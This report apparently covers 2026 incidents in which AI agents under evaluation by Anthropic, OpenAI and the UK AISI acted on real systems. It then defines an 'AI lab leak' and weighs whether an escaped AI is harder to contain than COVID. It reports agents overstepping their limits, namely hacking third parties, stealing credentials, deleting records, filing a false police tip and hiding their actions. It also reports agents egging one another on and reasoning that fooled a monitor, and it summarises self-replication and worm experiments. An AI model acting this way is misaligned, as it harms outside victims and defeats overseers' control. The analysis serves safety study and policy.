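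When fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown the material from the incident one piece at a time, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly made that judgment about roughly 1% of them. At one point it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and not acceptable, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

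Anthropic also re-ran the model from just before it committed to the plan, after editing the transcript to make the internet look more obviously real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model stopped uploading the package by the original route only when it was told unambiguously that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. These results make it hard to treat the incident as an innocent misunderstanding, although the edited transcripts are artificial and Anthropic found no sign that the model knew it was being misleading.

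In another experiment relevant to AISI's missing instructions, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of cases when the reminder came immediately before its next step, in 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier, and in none when there was no reminder. AISI's most serious run lasted more than a day, so a single sentence at the start might have had little effect by the end.

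Anthropic reports that in its own four incidents Claude never hid its actions or tried to coordinate with other agents. That assessment excludes the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 hid its actions and an agent offered to coordinate with others. The same model can evidently behave worse under other conditions than Anthropic's four incidents suggest.

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, are not directly comparable with AISI's one in twelve. Anthropic counted every hacking test in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, while AISI's figure comes from a single difficult exercise in which every agent was online and some had faulty instructions. When Anthropic built a test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30%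 of the time. None of these numbers is an estimate of how often Claude does such things for ordinary users, because the tests removed safeguards that are in place when they use it.

Anthropic also tested its monitoring against the incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated.

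### Visa applications and a false tip to the police

On 9 October Anthropic reported more cases, which it considers much less serious. It found them in a wider search that included tests where Claude was meant to have internet access, and most were unrelated to hacking exercises.

The State Department said Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through its public website. A spokesman said in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* that all were incomplete and that the department processed none of them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. Anthropic's report describes a model that submitted a real government form when it could not use the practice copy. Anthropic did not name the agency, so it is unclear whether that form was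 one of the visa applications.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip through the page's form, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page had described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the department's crime centre. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anybody. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

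In the most technically serious of the October cases, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server, and used that flaw to finish its calculations. In two other cases, websites had exposed access tokens (strings that work like passwords), and Claude Mythos 5 used them to reach public data that normally costs money.

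These cases matter because the tasks were ordinary. Many were unclear or impossible, as in the hacking tests, but nobody had asked Claude to attack anything. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### OpenAI and Meta

On the day of AISI's disclosure, OpenAI reported another incident, in which a misconfigured test let one of its models exploit a real website. The site had the same name as a fictional target, according to the software company Hexnode. Claude Opus 4.7 had made almost exactly the same mistake, and AISI's agent had picked its GitHub project through a similar confusion. Invented names are evidently a poor way to keep an agent within a test when it can search the internet for a match.

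Meta also disclosed an incident in early August, involving a model that Irregular was testing. Cimpanu (2026) reported it under the headline *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*.

The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* mentions that OpenAI's agents also had unintended contact with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Census Bureau. It adds that the research laboratory Transluce recorded a crude, failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents thought to be connected with OpenAI.

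Both leading American laboratories halted some of their work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported Anthropic's pause on 1 September. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company describes the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and says its frontier training now runs without a live connection. The model gained access even though OpenAI had already tightened its isolation of test environments by September because of Astra.

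### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed its own intruder, and people on GitHub recognised AISI's agent as a source of malware. In the other cases, the laboratories usually found the incidents themselves, often long afterwards. Anthropic discovered the false police tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic told the State Department about the first visa applications more than a year after they were made.

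| Date | Who ran the test | How the agent reached the outside | Harm found | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 and May 2026 | Anthropic | Public form on a live government website | 20 incomplete visa applications, none processed | Anthropic, in a review that began in July 2026 |
| January 2026 | Anthropic, in a partner's environment | Misconfiguration left the internet open | Break-in to third parties' systems | Anthropic, August 2026 |
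| April 2026 onwards (three cases) | Anthropic, in a partner's environment | Misconfiguration left the internet open | Bulk copying of user data and deletion of records at one company; entry to a security company's database and to third-party accounts | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| 8 to 13 July 2026 | OpenAI | Zero-day in software for fetching packages | Theft of credentials, private code and five customer datasets from Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
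| 18 July 2026 | Anthropic | Live web pages used for example tasks | False murder tip, stopped by a spam filter | Anthropic, 28 September 2026 |
| 25 to 28 July 2026 | AISI | Internet access that AISI had granted | No real-world harm found; brief access to a stranger's isolated test environment | AISI, 28 July 2026, after a Tor alert |

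## What counts as an AI lab leak

No laboratory has reported that a model's weights left its computers in any of these incidents. The agents acted on outside systems while the models stayed where they were, and they reached those systems in different ways. The term "AI lab leak" can refer to four different events:

- **An agent breaks out of its sandbox** while its weights stay on the laboratory's computers, as happened at OpenAI in July.
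- **An agent with internet access goes beyond its task**, as AISI's agents did.
- **Somebody leaves a test connected to the internet by mistake**, and the agent acts on real systems. Anthropic's hacking tests went wrong in this way.
- **A model's weights leave the laboratory.** A thief might copy them, the model might copy itself out, or the developer might publish them.

An AI lab leak is an event in which a system under development or test reaches the outside world without its operators' permission. It doesn't matter whether the agent broke through a barrier, what it believed or who was at fault. This is useful because people still disagree about all three in the July cases, and an event can be called a leak before those disagreements are settled.

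### Acting outside and getting out

*On the Loose* (2026), an essay from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, distinguishes between an AI agent acting outside its developer's computers and its weights being copied out of them. OpenAI's agents reached the internet and Hugging Face's network, but their weights kept running on OpenAI's own computers, so as a last resort somebody could have found the right machines and unplugged them. A lab would not have that option if a copy of the weights were running on someone else's hardware.

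The essay states as fact that the agents did not copy themselves out. According to Platformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the public evidence does not rule out agents having copied out their weights after 12 July, or having set up lasting copies of themselves inside OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and the independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues stopped at the start of that period. However, the cluster supported the virtual machines in which agents carry out their actions, and OpenAI did not necessarily keep the weights there. Patel has identified a gap in the evidence, but there is no positive sign that any weights left.

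A hidden copy inside OpenAI would fall between an AI acting outside and an AI getting out. The weights would still be on the company's property, but staff couldn't unplug the machine running the copy without knowing which one it was. OpenAI has already had this difficulty, as it took until 29 July to find the last running version of the prototype.

### Cases that test the definition

AISI's incident was a lab leak because the agents acted on real people without AISI's permission. AISI is correct that it "was not a case of a model escaping its secure test environment", but a definition that required an escape would exclude the case in which an agent lied to strangers.

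It is harder to say what AISI had permitted, because it had allowed internet access and had not told the agents to leave people alone. Counting everything not forbidden as permitted would allow what the agents did, along with any other harm that testers failed to foresee. A better test, from *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026), is what a reasonable person would have taken a request to mean. A reasonable person would not think that permission to download tools included permission to send malware to a volunteer programmer. This test needs human judgement, and some cases will be close. For example, AISI counted looking up the project's maintainers as an unsanctioned action, though that is much less clearly unauthorised than attacking them.

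In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the company had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that the instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag. These cases were lab leaks too, because neither Anthropic nor its partner had agreed to an attack on a real company. The models' beliefs may affect how much blame they or their training deserve. But if those beliefs determined whether a leak had occurred, a laboratory could avoid ever having one by telling every model that it was in a simulation.

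A laboratory may permit only some of an agent's actions during a test, so permission has to be judged for each action. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sandbox. It succeeded and sent a message to the researcher. It also published details of its actions online without being asked. The escape was part of the exercise, so only the publication was a leak.

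The condition about development or testing also needs care, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on public release when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI was testing a version of Sol with its cyber classifiers off, which ordinary customers could not use. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had to shut down her own agent when it began deleting her emails and ignored her orders to stop. Her agent behaved similarly, but it was in everyday use, so this was not a lab leak and rules for laboratories would not have helped her much.

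The definition also leaves out serious events inside a laboratory. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents at four companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. The incidents included sandbox escapes and attempts to cover tracks. An agent that leaves its sandbox but gets no further than the company's own network has only come close to leaking, so a regulator told only about leaks would miss that warning.

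Stealing the weights of a model still in development would be a lab leak, even if nobody had yet run the copy. Strictly, the definition would exclude the theft of weights from a model already on sale through a website, because testing would be over. This is awkward, since the developer would have lost control of the model in the same way.

Publishing a model's weights is not a leak, because the developer means to do it, but that intent doesn't limit what other people do with the model afterwards. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July. Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that nothing can now stop someone from using it for an attack.

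A criminal who uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital is misusing it. This is not a leak, because the person running the model wants the attack to happen. Victims may be unable to tell misuse from a leak at first, and Hugging Face initially suspected an attacker of this kind.

### "Rogue", "genie" or a human decision

People disagree about whether the July agents "went rogue" partly because they define the term differently. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denies that the agent ran amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research accepts "rogue", but only to mean that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended. Samuel Hammond reserves the term for an AI that has escaped its servers and is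 evading human control, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Nothing known to have happened at Hugging Face meets that definition.

Later evidence counts against Woodward's claim that the agent did what it was asked, though the claim looked reasonable in July. In *The first known runaway AI agent*, Alderson quotes the benchmark's task description, which tells an agent to run any command it likes on a target server, and calls this "about as adversarial as instructions get". But Wijk and colleagues reported in August that the agents' instructions allowed only one route into the target, through a specified flaw. Hobbhahn had already said that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task.

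If the agents were simply doing what hacking agents do, the remedy is a better-built test. The computer scientist Cal Newport takes this view and blames OpenAI's sloppiness. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have found a way to isolate the test environment completely. Stephen Casper of Harvard said it should be standard to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions rather than judge each step alone. Both precautions are sensible whichever view of the agents is right.

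#### The genie

Schneier compares an AI agent to a genie because people never spell out everything they want, so an agent can always find an unwelcome way to satisfy a request. He points out in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) that "you can't filter for bad instructions because the instructions were fine".

Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe two forms of this behaviour. A "Dionysus" genie misunderstands the request, like an agent that buys a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee. A "golem" genie understands the request but harms other people to fulfil it, for instance by hacking an airline to book a seat. Schneier's July essay treated OpenAI's case as a misunderstanding, in which the model did not distinguish solving the puzzle from stealing the solution. The agents' logs, published a month later, fit the golem description better. OpenAI's *The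 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued in order to get the solution.

Schneier and Raghavan propose to measure the problem with a "Genie coefficient", the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did. Testers would give agents tempting shortcuts and some tasks that nobody could complete honestly, then weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also run the same model with different amounts of freedom to find out which limits work. The results would be useful to a regulator, but the tests would recreate the conditions in which OpenAI's and AISI's agents misbehaved, so they would need stronger containment than either organisation had in July.

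In his essay on the OpenAI hack, Schneier argues instead that attempts at control are futile, because comparable models will soon be available everywhere, and that governments should make sure defenders have the best AI. His argument is strongest for models whose weights have been published and much weaker for a lab's own tests, where the agents run on the lab's machines and better monitoring could have stopped them.

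#### The people who set up the test

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Hannes Cools objects that describing an agent as acting alone shifts some criticism away from OpenAI. Ahmed (2026), writing in Fortune, also warns that human-like language can obscure who is accountable. Eryk Salvaggio makes this case most fully in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, where he calls the agents "off leash" rather than rogue. OpenAI removed the safeguards, set impossible tasks, gave the agents no way to quit and left a route to the internet through Artifactory.

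OpenAI's own findings support much of this. Before July, the company already used monitors to read its models' chains of thought in many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Salvaggio goes too far in writing that OpenAI "turned off all of the model's safety mechanisms". Sol's cyber classifiers were off, but it was otherwise the publicly released model. Wijk and colleagues understood that the prototype was not a "helpful-only" model, meaning one made to comply with any request. Anthropic's models also kept their safety training during the tests that went wrong. The missing safeguards help explain why nobody stopped the agents, but not why the agents attacked outsiders.

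In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport objects to reading the agents' written reasoning as the private thoughts of a plotter, since a language model produced the text in response to prompts. Even so, the text can help predict what an agent will do next, so a monitor that reads it can be useful. A laboratory can act on the monitor's warning without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

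If human decisions are the main problem, the remedy is rules on who may switch off a safeguard, what monitoring must be running and who pays for any damage.

#### Misaligned aims

Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intended. Astral Codex Ten argues that an agent can be misaligned even if it was "only doing what it was told". In the classic thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. Language models seemed to avoid this danger while they mostly imitated human writing. But developers now also train them to succeed at long tasks, which can lead them to put success ahead of the limits their developers had in mind.

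OpenAI found that training had rewarded an agent for taking over a machine to finish an exercise, which supports this view. It also found that agents took on each other's goals. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline.

The remedy here is to change what training rewards. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. Clearer instructions seem a poor substitute, because Anthropic found that its reminder about scope wore off within a few steps.

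Nobody yet knows how well such training will work. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that the best scientists in the world still don't know how to prevent incidents of this kind. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, therefore wants outside oversight of how companies use their most advanced models internally, which she compares to the oversight of laboratories that handle deadly pathogens. She bases this rule for companies on how the models behave, so accepting that the agents were misaligned does not mean excusing the people who ran them.

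In AISI's case, responsibility is divided between Anthropic, which trained Mythos 5, and AISI, which set up the test. A rule on test setup would have applied to AISI, and a rule on training to Anthropic.

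## Whether an escaped AI is harder to contain than COVID

IBTimes UK made the comparison with COVID in two sentences about hosts, borders and open connections. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

- Software spreads faster than a virus.
- Software needs no host and has no border to cross.
- An escaped AI is harder to detect than an infection.
- An AI can adapt to the measures people take against it.
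- Nobody can recall an AI once copies of it exist.

There is evidence for all five, but it comes from different kinds of software. The programs that spread fastest across the internet were tiny and could not adapt, while the models that adapt best are enormous and need special hardware. The argument also treats two different events as one, an agent acting on outside computers and a model's weights leaving the laboratory. COVID spread by making copies of itself, so only a model whose weights have left the laboratory resembles it.

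### Speed

Some software has spread far faster than any disease. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between computers running Microsoft database software, doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Paxson, Savage and colleagues concluded in a later article that this was too fast for any human response.

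Estimates of COVID's early spread depend on the method. In *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020) calculated that the number of infected people in Wuhan doubled every 2.3 to 3.3 days, compared with six or seven days in earlier estimates. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* gives 2.5 days for Hubei, the province around Wuhan, in late January and early February 2020. Slammer doubled about 25,000 times faster than that.

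The WannaCry worm of 2017 spread more slowly than Slammer but did more harm. It encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted the National Health Service (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). A patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for months.

Slammer could move so quickly because it was so small. Weaver, Staniford and colleagues give its total size as 404 bytes in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, which fits in a single packet of internet traffic. A large AI model would take much longer to copy. The leading laboratories don't publish the size of their models, but suppose, for illustration, that a model's weights take up one terabyte and the connection carries one gigabit a second without interruption. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so the copy would take 8,000 seconds, or about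 2.2 hours. Slammer would cross the same connection in about three millionths of a second. A connection ten times faster would cut the model's copying time to about 13 minutes.

The copy then needs somewhere to run. Large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are expensive, specialised chips found mostly in data centres. Holding a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If every copy made another copy every 2.2 hours without fail, there would be about 1,800 copies after one day, and they would need some 23,000 GPUs. After two days they would need more than 40 million. Guan and colleagues note that GPUs of the classes they used have shipped in the millions over the past four years, so the growth would have to stop during the second day even if nobody intervened. In practice it would stop much sooner, because most of those GPUs are already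 in use and their owners would notice if their own work stopped running.

Compressing the weights or using a smaller model shortens the transfer time. But for the largest models, transfer time matters less than the supply of hardware that can host them.

### Hosts, borders and models that copy themselves

An agent needs little more than an open connection to act on distant computers while its weights stay where they are. But a copy of the model needs a host, just as a virus does, and researchers have been testing whether models can copy themselves onto one.

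AISI's RepliBench of 2025 divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computers, getting the model's weights out, setting them up on a new machine, and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring above 50% on 15 of 20 task families when given ten attempts at each task. The tasks were separate exercises, so a good score did not show that the model could replicate itself from start to finish. AISI later reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that it had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

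In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the steps together. They work with Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities. They told an agent to break into a server through a flaw in a web application, steal the login details, copy a model across and start it running. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Leaving out the runs in which the agent refused to take part, the results were:

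| Model doing the hacking | Weights it copied | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |

Qwen is a family of Chinese models with published weights. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish theirs, so those rows measure skill at installing a model rather than stealing one from a laboratory. The improvement within a year is still large, and Astra, released in September with a Critical rating for hacking, would presumably do better.

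Copies could also make further copies. In one run Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, using a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human stepped in after the initial instruction. The researchers then stopped the run.

These were easy targets. Each server had one simple flaw, no defences, login details in a convenient place and a suitable GPU, and the agent knew its address. Air and colleagues did not test whether agents could find reachable, vulnerable machines with GPUs, which they think is probably the main obstacle to self-replication on the real internet. They had also told the agents to copy themselves. There is less evidence that models do so unprompted, and it comes from contrived situations. In one earlier experiment they cite, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80% of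 trials, but only after researchers had trained it on documents saying that its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests.

Guan and colleagues built a program closer to a traditional worm and designed it to spread. It used a published model small enough to run on a single GPU, and they released it on an isolated network of 33 machines. When it took over a machine without a GPU, it used that machine to reach further targets and sent the computation back to a machine that had one. This design weakens the objection about scarce hosts, because ordinary office computers and internet-connected devices can extend the worm's reach even though they cannot run the model.

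Over 15 runs of seven days each, the worm gained full control of an average of 23 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20. It took about five days to reach half the network, and at first the number of copies rose in a straight line instead of doubling. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had security software. In the main runs, a shared pool of GPUs ran the worm's AI model, so the worm could have spread more slowly without it. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm set up the model on a new machine in 69% of 32 attempts.

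| What spread | Observed speed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | The real internet, using one flaw |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Hundreds of thousands of computers within days | The real internet, on machines without an available patch |
| Early COVID in Hubei, 2020 | Doubled about every 2.5 days | A population with no immunity |
| Palisade's self-copying model, 2026 | Three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes | Servers chosen to be vulnerable, each with a GPU |
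| The AI-driven worm of Guan and colleagues, 2026 | Half of 33 machines in about five days | An undefended test network |

National borders did not slow the Palisade model down, but they do complicate the response. *Infinite Potential*, by the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which players acted out a US government response to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. The players found that they needed to establish who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. Technical barriers such as firewalls and separate networks do slow software down, and OpenAI's agents needed a zero-day to cross one.

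The premise about hosts is wrong for copies of a model. A new virus can infect nearly anyone, but only a small fraction of computers can run a capable model, and even fewer of those also have an unpatched security flaw.

### Detection

People infected with COVID developed symptoms after an average of five and a half days. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intruder on their networks. OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice its escaped agents in July, and some of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months. On timing alone, the claim that an AI is harder to detect looks reasonable.

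However, computers keep better records than people do. IBTimes UK emphasises that most of the agents' actions in the Hugging Face attack failed, and that the failures hid the ones that worked. The company still recovered the successful actions and published a timeline within two weeks. Epidemiologists studying COVID had no comparable record of infections. To estimate how often people passed on the virus before they felt ill, *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2020) had to reconstruct the likely dates of infection for 40 pairs of patients.

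A model that copies itself would also leave traces, including very large file transfers, heavy GPU use and scans for new targets, but legitimate work in data centres produces similar activity all day. The Palisade agents also varied their methods, sometimes sending the weights directly and sometimes downloading them again from Hugging Face.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists about how an outsider might detect an AI beyond human control. They think the most reliable method is to monitor traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that depends on such a model has to contact it at every step. They rate the chance of detecting a model copying itself as low with public information, but high with regulatory access to companies' data. Monitoring cloud traffic works much less well against a model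 that runs entirely on one hijacked machine, as the worm of Guan and colleagues could. When they wrote in June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed real case on which to test these methods.

An escaped AI may go unnoticed for as long as a COVID infection did, or longer, but investigators have a much better chance of working out afterwards where it went.

### Adaptation

An AI agent can adapt faster than a virus. A virus adapts through random mutations, most of which do nothing useful, and a better version becomes common only after many infections. An agent can read an error message and try something else a few seconds later. Even so, viral adaptation can make an outbreak much harder to control. The Alpha variant of COVID caused a surge of cases in Britain and forced the government to impose stricter measures, as Thompson, Bansal and colleagues note in *Infectious disease outbreak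 controllability*.

Guan and colleagues tested this on three targets whose flaws became public only after their model's training had ended. Given the public information about those flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It sometimes rewrote its own code to get past security controls on the machine it was attacking. The researchers therefore put their containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach it. OpenAI's agents adapted similarly in July, finding a new way onto the internet within about a day of the company's repairs.

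An organisation can stop a worm like WannaCry by installing one patch, whereas an AI-driven worm can look for another way in. But many defences work without knowing the method of attack in advance. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing a network into small parts and checking every request for access, so that an intruder who takes over one machine cannot easily reach the rest. They call their own test network, which had no such divisions, a worst case in this respect. Their worm also failed in more than half of its attempts to exploit a flaw, usually because it identified the right attack but wrote faulty code. Such errors will become less common as models improve.

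An exact copy of a model is no better at adapting than the original, but the program that makes the copy could also alter the weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which each generation inherits slightly changed weights from its parent. A capable agent hardly needs to evolve this way, since it can already change its plan during a single attack. Of the five premises, adaptation has the strongest evidence.

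### Recall

A worm made of many independent copies cannot be shut down from one place. In the design that Guan and colleagues tested, if defenders shut down some of the machines, the surviving copies keep running and can attack the cleaned machines again. A set of weights can also sit on a disconnected disk, where no monitoring will find it, and be run again years later.

The most pessimistic assessment is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper about an AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the US government. Vermeer considers three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice: using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over wide areas, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one. None looks reliable. The pulses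 would come from nuclear explosions in space, which could wreck the power supply and provoke nuclear retaliation. The internet has too many redundant routes for anyone to be sure of shutting it down, and trying would cut people off from essential services. The hunting programs do not exist yet and might themselves get out of control. Vermeer concludes that the priority must be to prevent such a situation.

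That conclusion depends on an extreme scenario. Vermeer assumes that the AI is already spread across the world, or soon will be, and can survive without people to maintain its hardware. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or isolating part of a network. People would try these first against a handful of copies, so the paper offers little guidance on whether they could contain a smaller escape.

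This premise also doesn't justify ranking AI above COVID, because nobody managed to recall COVID either. The SARS epidemic of 2002 to 2004 ended after about 800 deaths, but the virus that causes COVID has killed millions of people and still circulates.

### The epidemiologists' test

Epidemiologists consider more than speed when they judge whether an outbreak can be controlled. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) starts with two quantities. R₀ is the average number of people that each case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. Theta (θ) is the share of those infections that come from people who have no symptoms at the time.

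If health workers isolated every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms appeared, the disease could spread only from people without symptoms, and each case would infect R₀ × θ people on average. The outbreak would shrink if that number were below one and grow if it were above one.

For SARS in Hong Kong, Fraser and colleagues used an R₀ of 2 to 4 and found that θ was below 11%. Even the highest values give 4 × 0.11 = 0.44, so isolating patients could end the epidemic. People with SARS were most infectious several days after they fell ill, which left time to isolate them.

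COVID failed the same test. Ferretti and colleagues estimated in March 2020 that each case infected 2.0 others. Of these, 0.9 caught the virus from people who had not yet developed symptoms, 0.1 from people who never did, 0.2 from contaminated surroundings and 0.8 from people with symptoms. Isolating everyone with symptoms would still leave 1.2 infections per case, so the epidemic would keep growing. If isolation prevented only three quarters of the infections from people with symptoms, the figure would be 1.4. The estimates are uncertain, but even the lowest value of θ in their range, 50%, gives exactly 1.0 with the same R₀. With Sanche and colleagues' much higher R₀ of 5.7, isolation could succeed only if θ were below about 18%.

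Quarantining patients' contacts could have helped contain COVID, but Ferretti and colleagues calculated that tracing those contacts by hand was too slow. They proposed a phone app that would alert contacts immediately.

The formula doesn't include speed because Fraser and colleagues assumed that isolation is immediate. In reality, a person who waits two days to be isolated keeps infecting others, and those infections count towards θ. A fast-spreading disease is harder to control largely because more infections happen during any given delay.

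### The same test for an AI

For a model whose weights have left the laboratory, each part of the test has a rough equivalent:

| In an epidemic | For an escaped model |
|---|---|
| An infected person | A computer running a copy of the model |
| R₀ | The number of further working copies that each copy makes if nobody intervenes |
| Symptoms | An alert, or another sign that somebody recognises |
| θ | The share of copying that happens before anyone acts on the sign |
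| Isolation | Disconnecting the machine and cancelling any stolen credentials |

Nobody has measured R₀ for an AI on the real internet, but a hypothetical example shows how it could be calculated. Suppose each copy can find five suitable machines and tries each one once, taking an hour per attempt. Suppose also that it succeeds a third of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did in the Palisade tests. If nobody intervenes, each copy makes 5 × ⅓ ≈ 1.67 new copies on average, so the number of copies grows.

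If the defenders take ten days to notice, each copy has finished all five attempts long before they act. All the copying happens before detection, so θ is 1 and shutting machines down afterwards does not slow the growth. If they shut each machine down after two hours, the copy has made only two of its five attempts, so θ is 0.4, the product is 0.67 and the outbreak dies out. Alerts that reach someone within minutes, which Hugging Face has now introduced, could therefore determine whether defenders contain an outbreak.

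Lowering R₀ itself below 1 would also pass the test. If each copy could find only two suitable machines, R₀ would be 0.67, and the number of copies would fall even if nobody noticed for months. Patching software, guarding GPUs and dividing up networks all reduce R₀, and they work before anyone knows that a model has escaped. Given how long detection took in July, these measures are safer to rely on.

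Unlike a person with COVID, who stops infecting others after recovering or dying, a copy of a model keeps running for as long as it has power and a connection. An outbreak with R₀ below one can therefore still leave a few copies running indefinitely. Thompson and colleagues point out that "under control" can mean eliminating a disease from an area, keeping each case from infecting more than one other person, or holding the number of severe cases to a tolerable level. In 2022, Britain aimed only to stop its mpox outbreak from growing, because it could not eliminate the disease in the time available. That would be a poor standard for a capable AI, since a single copy might be enough to hack a hospital.

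### If the weights stay in the laboratory

An escaped agent is easier to contain than COVID if its weights stay on the laboratory's machines and somebody notices the escape, because the laboratory can shut those machines down. In July the agents recruited one another in a way that resembled contagion, but OpenAI could still have stopped them all at once, which no health authority has ever been able to do with every case of a disease.

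Stopping the agents does not undo what they have done, so victims still have to cancel stolen credentials and remove malicious software.

An escaped agent could also install a second agent, which would keep running after the laboratory shut down the first. In the Palisade tests, the Claude and GPT models installed a different model, whose weights anyone can download, along with the software and instructions it needed to run as an agent. They never moved their own weights. A second agent of this kind would probably be less capable than the original, but the laboratory would have no way to shut it down. No such case came to light in July.

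All of this assumes that the laboratory knows its weights are still on its servers. A Substack post, *…but have the weights left the server?*, argues that people should demand proof of this after every escape. The demand is reasonable, because the right response is very different if the weights have left.

### If the weights leave

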